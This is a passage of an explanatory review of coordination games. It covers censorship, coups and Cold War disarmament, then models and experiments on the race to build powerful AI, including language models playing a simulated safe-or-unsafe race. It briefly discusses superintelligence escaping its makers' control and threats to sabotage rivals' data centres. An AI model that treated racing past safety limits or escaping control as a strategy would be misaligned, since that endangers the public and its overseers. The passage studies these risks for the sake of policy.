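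The researchers sorted the posts into 85 topics and looked for bursts, short periods in which people suddenly wrote much more about a topic. They found 87 and traced each to an event. For each burst, they took the percentage of posts censors removed during it and subtracted the percentage removed from the same topic at other times.

| Event behind the burst | Average change in the share removed |
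|---|---|
| Protest or other potential for collective action | +27 points |
| Government policy | −1 point |
| Other news | −4 points |

Censors removed posts about protests whether the writers supported the government or attacked it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a false rumour that the iodine in it protected against radiation, and censors removed posts about this too. They also removed posts on a local website that praised an environmental campaigner, even though the central government supported him, probably because he had a record of organizing people. The two other targets were pornography and criticism of the censors.

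The pattern fits Chwe's emphasis on common knowledge better than it fits Kuran's theory. In Kuran's theory, each open complaint makes the next critic bolder, so a government should suppress angry posts even when nobody is organizing anything. Chinese officials may have judged that large numbers of people could curse a policy without learning when or where to meet. King and colleagues also found that most removals happened within a day, across a very large number of sites. In Edmond's model, a regime has difficulty controlling many sources of information unless it has economies of scale, which China seems to have achieved.

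The researchers could not see what people were too frightened to write, or what automatic filters blocked before publication. To avoid part of this problem, they wrote their own posts and submitted them to Chinese sites at random. In this experiment, published in 2014, they again found that censors mainly targeted posts about collective action.

Later work suggests that censors tolerate less criticism than earlier research had indicated. In 2019 Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued that some of the criticism in the earlier data was written in response to official requests for public comment on policy. When they accounted for this, they found that censors did target critical posts. Rulers may fear gatherings most and still care about complaints.

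### Soldiers who want to be on the winning side

During a coup, soldiers have hours to choose a side, and a mistake can be fatal. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats this choice as a coordination game and tests the idea against 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes the problem as poor information, since soldiers on the ground can't easily tell whether the coup is succeeding.

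Suppose a loyal soldier values being on the winning side at 10 if the government wins and 6 if the plotters win, and being on the losing side at 0. He should join the coup if he thinks its chance of success is above 10/16, or 62.5 percent, even though he would rather the government survived. If enough loyal soldiers think this and join, the coup will succeed. The situation differs from a stag hunt because the soldier has no safe option and neither outcome is better for everyone, but in both cases expectations can be self-fulfilling. Plotters therefore need to make their victory look settled. A radio station is useful because one announcement can reach every barracks at once, and each commander knows that the others are listening.

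Rank affects how plotters can convince the rest of the military that a coup will succeed. Generals can use normal orders and meetings with other commanders, while colonels control some units but have to persuade the rest. Sergeants and privates start with neither access to those meetings nor control of units. In Singh's data, coups by senior officers succeed most often and coups by the lower ranks least often. However, generals also tend to start with more troops, so their success doesn't by itself show that beliefs decide coups.

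Ghana is Singh's main example, as Anderson (2016) notes. On 15 May 1979 Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings led a small, failed mutiny in the capital, Accra. He was on trial for it when soldiers from the ranks freed him early on 4 June and took him to the national broadcasting station. He announced on the radio that the ranks had taken over, long before they controlled the country. Loyal troops under the army commander, Major General Neville Odartey-Wellington, fought back, and both sides used the radio to try to win over the rest of the army. Odartey-Wellington was killed in the fighting, and the military government had fallen by the end of the day.

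A coup from the lowest ranks had beaten the army's generals, and the forces each side had at dawn do not easily explain why. But Rawlings's public trial had made him popular in the three weeks since his first attempt, and many soldiers wanted revenge on corrupt senior officers. Some of those who joined him may have done so because they preferred his cause, not merely because they expected him to win.

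Singh also examined the attempt to remove Gorbachev in August 1991. The plotters controlled Soviet state television but failed to look like winners. Their leader's hands shook at a press conference, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, defying them from on top of a tank. They gave up within three days. Singh reports a strong correlation between looking like the winner and winning. Looking like the winner may help plotters win, but plotters with more support also find it easier to take a station and sound confident, so support could explain both. Cases in which plotters held the station and still lost can help distinguish between these explanations.

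Turkey had another coup attempt in July 2016, after Singh's book appeared. Soldiers made a presenter on state television read out their declaration, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan soon appeared on a private channel by video call from a phone and asked people to go into the streets. The coup collapsed by the next day. Seizing the state channel had not stopped Erdoğan from reaching the public, though the soldiers had also failed to capture him.

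### Soviet concessions and the price of keeping an army

In the last years of the Cold War, disarming required trust. Kydd's theory predicts that a peaceful Soviet government would have made concessions that were too damaging for an aggressive one to copy, and that Western governments would have trusted it more as a result.

Gorbachev gave up a great deal. He and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 (Brookings 2016). The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. The treaty also allowed inspectors to visit missile sites, as Jervis had recommended for rivals who can't read each other's intentions.

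A year later Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and 10,000 tanks without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, together with units trained to cross rivers under fire. A Soviet army would have needed these forces to invade Western Europe.

The effect on Western beliefs is less clear. President George H. W. Bush took office a few weeks after that speech and spent months reviewing policy before committing to work with Gorbachev. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter on relations between the two countries from 1985 to 1990, compares the view that each side came to trust the other with the view that both remained uncertain. The United States could welcome the withdrawals without trusting Gorbachev, because having fewer tanks at the front made the Soviet army less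 dangerous whoever commanded it.

A different explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the Cold War. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that other scholars had underestimated the economic pressure on the Soviet Union. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took power in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster, by estimates that probably overstated Soviet growth. Before the First World War, Britain's economy had grown only 0.8 points a year more slowly than Germany's, and that was enough to alarm British leaders and change the country's foreign policy. The Soviet economy was largest relative to the American one in 1970, when it was at most 57 percent of the size.

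Disarmament is weaker evidence of goodwill when a state is poor or in economic decline, because the state may be disarming to save money. In the earlier example of Kydd's theory, an aggressor that withdrew its tanks would be only 0.1 worse off. If the tanks became so expensive that giving them up saved more than that, an aggressor would withdraw them just as a peaceful state would, and its rival would learn nothing about its intentions.

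Some of the retreat began before Gorbachev. In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Trachtenberg cites evidence that Soviet leaders had already capped the growth of military spending. In 1980–81 they had privately abandoned the Brezhnev Doctrine, their claimed right to keep allied countries communist by force. Wohlforth sees the same reluctance to pay for force in their handling of Poland in those years.

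Brooks and Wohlforth's most useful test concerns Soviet hardliners, who felt the economic pressure but rejected Gorbachev's new ideas. If the hardliners also accepted retreat, his ideas were less necessary to explain it. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English replies that Brooks and Wohlforth give too much weight to economic causes and too little to others, especially the influence of Gorbachev's circle of "new thinkers".

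The economic account explains why the Soviet Union cut its forces better than it explains which forces it cut. A poor aggressor would have tried to save money at home and keep its tank divisions in East Germany. Gorbachev withdrew forces useful for an invasion, as Kydd's theory expects a peaceful state to do. He may have been both short of money and sincere. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves add that nuclear weapons gave the Soviet Union a margin of safety, which made retreat easier for many to accept. In the stag hunt's terms, nuclear weapons raised the payoff from trusting a rival who turns out to be hostile.

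American policy fits the stag hunt less well. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the Reagan and Bush administrations built the strategic arms talks around an idea of stability that supported American military superiority. If so, the United States was partly seeking an advantage while the Soviet Union made concessions, and the arms reductions were not simply the result of cooperation between equals.

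### Revolts that never happened

Scholars study Leipzig and the end of the Cold War because the outcomes were so remarkable, and choosing cases this way makes almost any explanation look better than it is. The New York Review of Books quotes a remark that nobody foresaw 1989 but everyone could explain it afterwards. Suppose surprisingly large crowds gather in twenty dictatorships and two of the governments fall. Someone who studies only those two will find a surprisingly large crowd before each collapse and may conclude that such crowds bring governments down, even though the other eighteen governments survived.

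Leipzig and Soviet policy are also not independent cases, so they should not count as two separate confirmations of the model. As part of the Soviet retreat, Gorbachev refused to rescue his allies, which removed the force that had saved the East German government in 1953. Restraint between the superpowers therefore helped make a joint revolt against that government possible.

Singh's data are better in this respect because they include failed coups, but they leave out officers who wanted to act and did nothing because they doubted their colleagues. Those officers chose the hare, as did East Germans who thought about marching in 1975 and stayed at home. Historians know little about either group, since people who never act have good reason to keep their plans secret. Failed revolts are easier to find. In East Germany in 1953 and in Beijing in 1989, huge numbers of people managed to act together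 but still lost because soldiers obeyed orders to shoot.

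## Models of AI developers: prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Nobody yet knows how the race to build more powerful AI will end, so much of the argument about it rests on models. In these models, developers or the governments behind them could slow down together, but each fears that the others won't. The main dispute is whether a developer would want to slow down even if it were sure the others would.

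### The first race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures how hostile the teams are to each other.

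Suppose skill is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and e is 1, so a rival's success is no better than a disaster. If two teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, each chooses a care level of 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, both choose complete safety. If the two fully hostile teams each learn their own skill, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes less care to make up for it. The risk is also 67 percent if they learn each other's skill too, because a leader takes less care when a rival is close behind.

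Trust plays no part in this race. Each team chooses how careful to be only once, so it cannot respond to another team's caution by becoming more cautious. Armstrong and colleagues derive only one equilibrium for each case.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, came closer to the stag hunt. They asked when competing companies would take the time to make their systems safe, and listed five conditions that help. Four concern the payoffs and lower the critical belief p\*: a large gain from cooperating together (R), a small gain from exploiting a cooperator (T), a heavy loss if everybody defects (a low P) and a small loss from cooperating alone (a high S). The fifth is trust, which raises a company's belief that the others will cooperate, the belief it compares with p\*. Askell and colleagues also doubted that being first is always an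 advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

### How the answer depends on the risk

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between governments to build superintelligence, an AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma. Advocates of an American project assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that racing is self-defeating as a result. A rival afraid of losing its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. If its makers lost control, a system able to defeat a great power could also destroy the country that built it. Even under control, it would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude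 that a government would build superintelligence only if it expected its rival to do so.

In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, joint restraint gives each side 10 and a race gives each 1. If only one side races, one gets 2 and the other 0. The usual reading of the table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. Their argument works only if the racer gets the 2. Then p\* is 1/9, so a government should hold back even if it is only 12 percent sure that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman infer that even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough. They add that the necessary confidence falls as the gap between joint restraint and joint racing widens, but this is not true in general. If the lone racer got 9.5 instead of 2, the gap would be just as wide and p\* would be 2/3.

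Other writers think a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the objection that an American pause would hand the advantage to China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can replace people at most or all mental work.) *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

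An example shows how both sides could be right, at different levels of risk. Two developers can each pause or race. If either races, there is a probability d of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both pause, each gets 50. If there is no disaster, a lone racer gets 90 and the one that paused gets 10, while two racers are equally likely to come first and get 50 each on average.

| Risk of disaster (d) | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Critical belief (p\*) |
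|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 72 | 8 | 40 | None: prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 25 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 36 | 4 | 20 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |

Racing alone yields 90(1 − d), which is more than 50 when d is below 4/9, or about 44 percent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that level and a stag hunt above it, where p\* is 0.8(1 − d)/d.

The 44 percent threshold is very high because the example treats a disaster, worth 0, as only slightly worse than losing safely, worth 10. If a disaster were instead worth −D, the threshold would be 40/(90 + D). With D at 310, about six times the value of a joint pause, the game would be a stag hunt at any risk above 10 percent. Two advisers who agree on the probability of disaster can therefore disagree about whether the game is a stag hunt, if one thinks extinction is far worse than losing to China and the other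 thinks they are about equally bad.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar division in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND. In their model, exactly one of two countries develops AGI. The winner gets A and the other gets B, and if either country hurries, both lose c because of the added danger. A careful country wins against a hurried one with probability x, which is below one half. A country that hurries alone gains (½ − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 16, and otherwise a coordination game in which p\* is 16/c. A country would need to be 80 percent sure that its rival would be careful if c were 20, but only 40 percent sure if c were 40.

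Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and benefit from ordinary progress in the meantime. If careful development brings more of these interim benefits, it can remain the better choice for both countries even when the benefit of reaching AGI first exceeds the danger. But the interim benefits matter less as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round, so restraint is most likely to fail when both countries think they are close.

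### When one state is ahead

In these examples, the rivals are equals. Roussel and colleagues give one state a lead and let both choose between racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of disaster if the racer wins, and pausing, which removes that risk. They measure the harm from a disaster, C, relative to the value of a safe win. The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest in which both sides have little doubt that superintelligence is possible.

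| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | A race is certain | Outcome depends on trust | A joint pause is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | C above 4.3 |
| 95% | Never | Never | C above 3.9 |

In the last row, when C is below 3.9, the leader pauses because it will probably still win, and the laggard races because it has no other way to catch up. Trust therefore matters most between equals. A distant laggard would race even if it were sure the leader had paused, though giving it a share of the benefits might stop it. Between equals, if the loser kept 30 percent of the prize, a joint pause would become possible once C reached 0.8 instead of 1.6.

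### Rivals who can see each other stop

A developer that chooses only once cannot react to what its rival does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on the more advanced firm's technology and lasts until both firms have stopped. A disaster ends both firms' profits, but without one, a firm that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it has built.

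If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it assumed that its rival's technology would stay at its current level. That assumption is too optimistic, because it makes every further step look like a gain in the firm's lead. Once the risk outweighs even this imagined gain, the firm has no reason to continue unless its rival does. Each firm knows that if it stops at that point, the other will see it and stop too, so neither goes further.

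Fudenberg and Koh's main example is a contest for market share. As a firm advances, the market it can serve grows at a rate of 0.3, and its share of that market depends on its lead, with a sensitivity of γ (gamma). When γ is 0, each firm always has half. A firm one step ahead has 73 percent when γ is 1 and 88 percent when γ is 2. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4.

When a firm is level with its rival, the next step raises its profits at a rate of 0.3 by enlarging the market and γ/2 by enlarging the firm's share of it. When γ is 1, the total is 0.8, so the upper limit is where the hazard has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, after about 3.5 steps.

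| Sensitivity of shares (γ) | Lower limit | Upper limit | Chance of disaster before the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |

If the firms could agree on when to stop, they would stop after 1.0 steps in all three cases, because two firms that stay level take no share from each other. When γ is 1, they face something like a prisoner's dilemma between 1.0 and 3.5 steps, since a firm that saw its rival stop would carry on. After 3.5 steps, when they have already run most of the risk, they are in a stag hunt, and seeing each other clearly is enough to make them stop.

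### Slow news and doubtful rivals

The upper limit depends on the second firm noticing immediately that the first has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the news arrives after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the risk of disaster.

In their numerical example, the hazard is 1, so disaster arrives after one period on average, and both firms would like to stop immediately. As a multiple of current profits, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.2, and stopping without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.7. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 periods on average to reach its rival, far longer than the average wait for disaster. But if the discount rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the hazard falls to 0.6, the same formula gives a threshold of 1.4 periods,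 which is shorter than the average wait for disaster of 1.7 periods.

With faster news, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first. A firm that waits for its rival to stop can build a small lead and then stop safely. Both firms therefore wait, and they push the technology past the upper limit. Faster news reduces the gain from waiting, so the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

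A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Suppose the news takes two periods to arrive on average and the other numbers match the original example. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give three zones of trust.

| Probability that the rival is willing to stop | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms stop at once, or both race until disaster |
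| Above 17% | Willing firms may stop at once, and are less and less likely to race forever as trust grows |

In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects a willing rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. In the top zone, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise keep racing. If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is willing, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most 4 percent. The required trust is low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

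Faster news of a rival's actions does not always help firms stop together. Suppose a firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes three periods to arrive, the two can still stop together. If it takes one period, they can't, because each would rather keep racing until it had confirmation that the other had stopped, so neither stops. If it takes half a period, a firm can profitably stop first because a willing rival will soon follow. An inspection system that is only somewhat faster could therefore weaken a fragile agreement.

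### Slowing down without stopping

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that stopping is permanent. Firms in their model can change speed at any time, from a full pause to a full race. The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a steady rate, more slowly than a racing firm advances. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm is above this safety threshold. Pacing means advancing in step with the threshold.

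Suppose the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm advances, and two firms start level with it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the discount rate is 3. The table shows each firm's payoff if both must choose permanently between racing and pacing, and the equilibria if they can respond to each other.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Race alone | Both race | Pace alone | One-time choice | If firms can respond |
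|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.29 | Both prefer a race | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing or pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.24 | Stag hunt | Pacing only |

The boundaries between the three cases are at hazards of 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms would rather race and accept the danger, so trust is not the problem. Between 0.5 and 1, the ability to respond turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game with two equilibria, much as repetition did in Skyrms's example. If one firm speeds up, its rival will race too, so each may prefer to keep pacing. But if both expect a race, neither can end it by slowing down alone.

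Above 1, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, at least when firms look only at their current positions. A leader that is level with the threshold can pace for a while and avoid all risk until its rival catches up. Avoiding that risk is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up. This is impossible in the example with d, where one racer is as dangerous as two, so a developer that pauses alone reduces nobody's risk.

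Pacing also has to start early enough. If the firms are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they keep racing because they would lose too much growth and be exposed to danger for too long while they waited.

Progress in safety makes the firms more willing to pace, because racing gains them less over pacing when pacing is faster. If the threshold rose at 0.8 of racing speed instead of half, the boundaries would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.45, the only equilibrium would then be pacing instead of racing.

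All this assumes that each firm can see how capable its rival's systems are, but a developer may have a much stronger model in-house than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows. With the same numbers, the firms can keep pacing with a lag of up to 0.61 periods when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6. When the hazard is above 1, they can keep pacing with any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the lag.

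Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that seeing rivals' hidden models makes restraint easier. In Armstrong's model, a team chooses its level of care once, so it can use what it knows only to judge how much it has to risk to win. Firms that can change speed can also use that knowledge to catch a rival that cheats. Openness is therefore more likely to help developers that have already agreed to slow down than developers that are racing.

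### Three doubtful assumptions

Most of these models have only two players. If five developers had to pause together and d were 0.6, each would need at least a 53 percent chance that all four others would pause before it was worth pausing itself. If they decided independently, each would have to be about 85 percent likely to pause. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies during a period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A rule that bound all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4 percent. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less.

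Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if each published its research immediately, since none could get ahead, but in practice companies publish late and leave things out.

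Another assumption is that rivals agree about the risk. Suppose one developer puts d at 0.6 and knows that the other puts it at 0.3. The optimist is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race. The pessimist expects this and estimates its own payoff at 20 if it also races and 4 if it pauses. It therefore races too, even though it thinks the race has a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster. A promise by the optimist to pause would not help, but evidence that convinced it the risk was higher would.

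If each developer estimates d with even a slight private error, doubt spreads as in Carlsson and van Damme's global game, until every developer with an estimate below about 62 percent races, not only those below 44 percent. A risk assessment that both sides publicly accept could make a joint pause possible again when d is between 44 and about 62 percent.

The models also assume that a disaster strikes all the players and that nobody else's losses count. A company that expected to bear only a quarter of the damage would act as if a d of 0.6 were 0.15, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about losses to society. If a disaster instead hurt only the developer that caused it, a developer that paused alone would keep its 10, and p\* at a d of 0.6 would fall from 0.53 to 0.42.

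A pause may not remove all the danger either. If a 20 percent risk of disaster remained while both developers paused, perhaps because somebody else was still racing, the joint pause would be worth 40 instead of 50. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma up to a d of 56 percent, and p\* would be 0.80 at a d of 60 percent.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

A threat can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma even though assurance cannot. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would keep the United States and China cooperating through the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres. In the example with d at 0.3, racing alone yields 63 and a joint pause yields 50, so a government would race even if it were certain that its rival had paused. If successful sabotage would leave a lone racer with only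 10, and the government expected at least a 25 percent chance of this, racing alone would be worth less than 50 on average and the game would become a stag hunt. If the chance were high enough, a government could also risk pausing without trusting its rival, because it could stop the rival later.

The threat works only if governments believe it. Katzke and Futerman think they should, because a state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might well risk a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons. But they count such an attack among the dangers of racing, since neither side could be sure it would stay limited. Companies, unlike governments, can't lawfully threaten to destroy each other's equipment.

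Sabotage also depends on data centres being easy to hit, so Schelling's worry about vulnerable weapons applies to them too. Each government has a reason to strike first and to hide or fortify its own data centres. If they were hidden, a rival would take longer to notice a sprint, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Restraint through assurance instead requires each side to let the other inspect it. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be smaller for superintelligence, because a project would need huge data centres that inspectors could tell apart from civilian ones, and governments could keep their military computing elsewhere.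 But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models profit from the same technology that creates the danger, which would make the two kinds of data centre hard to tell apart. And if both governments are also preparing for sabotage, an inspector who confirms that a data centre is idle also learns where it is and how well it is defended.

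## Experiments with simulated AI races and AI agents

Formal race models describe what developers would do if they worked out their best strategy. Three experiments published in 2026 tested what players actually do in simplified games of this kind. The players were people in the first experiment and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the other two.

### People as rival companies

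Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched people online in pairs and asked each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Each round also paid points:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
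|---|---|---|
| **You play Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **You play Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each. But a winner that had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. A company that lost the race always kept its points.

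Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect people's choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels, and 64 percent of the time at the 10 percent level, which the researchers added later.

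The rival's last move better predicted what people did. In one version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

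### When mutual safety pays

A single round of this race is what game theorists call Deadlock, not a stag hunt. A player earns 1.4 points more by choosing Unsafe than by choosing Safe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players get twice as much as two Safe ones, so neither player has any reason to want both to choose Safe. Only the risk that builds up over the whole race can make mutual safety worthwhile. The table applies Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas to players who make the same choice in every round.

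| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Critical belief (p\*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | None: Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 59 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 5.4 | None: prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 0.03 |

Players do better if both play Safe than if both play Unsafe once the maximum risk exceeds 13 percent, and the game is a stag hunt between about 52 and 92 percent. At 60 percent, a player should play Safe only if they are at least 68 percent sure that the rival will too. At 90 percent, being 3 percent sure is enough. Yet people played Unsafe as often at 90 percent as at 60 percent. Unsafe play should have nearly vanished at 90 percent if they had thought about the race as a choice between these two strategies.

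Players can also change course during the race, which makes a player who always chooses Safe easy to exploit. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step against a rival who plays Safe for all nine rounds. Even at the highest risk level, where the maximum chance of a setback is 90 percent, one Unsafe choice carries only a 10 percent chance, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Two players who always choose Safe are therefore not in equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

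Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that at 90 percent the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy the other's last move. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, someone using this strategy stays half a step behind. Over nine rounds, the strategy earns 16.6 points with no chance of a setback, compared with an expected 6.8 for playing Unsafe throughout. Staying just behind a reckless rival is therefore the safest position in this game, but it would not protect a developer from the disasters in most race models, which strike everyone.

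### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same race to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), with each model playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano played Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 nano, at 54 percent, came closest to the human rate of 56 percent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

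The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk for people (from the second round on) and for the five models with comparable figures.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
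| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 switched abruptly from almost always playing Unsafe when the risk was low to almost never playing it when the risk was high. This was closer to the best strategy under the payoffs than anything people did.

People varied far more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, and people produced all eleven, whereas every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. A model whose average matches the human average can still represent a group of people poorly, because the group includes both cautious and reckless players. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the best predictor for GPT-5 nano was its own position in the race.

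Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models. As the number of companies rose, GPT-5 nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither rate rose steadily, but these results are weak evidence about the effect of group size, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. GPT-5 nano behaved somewhat as the human study's title suggests, playing Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last.

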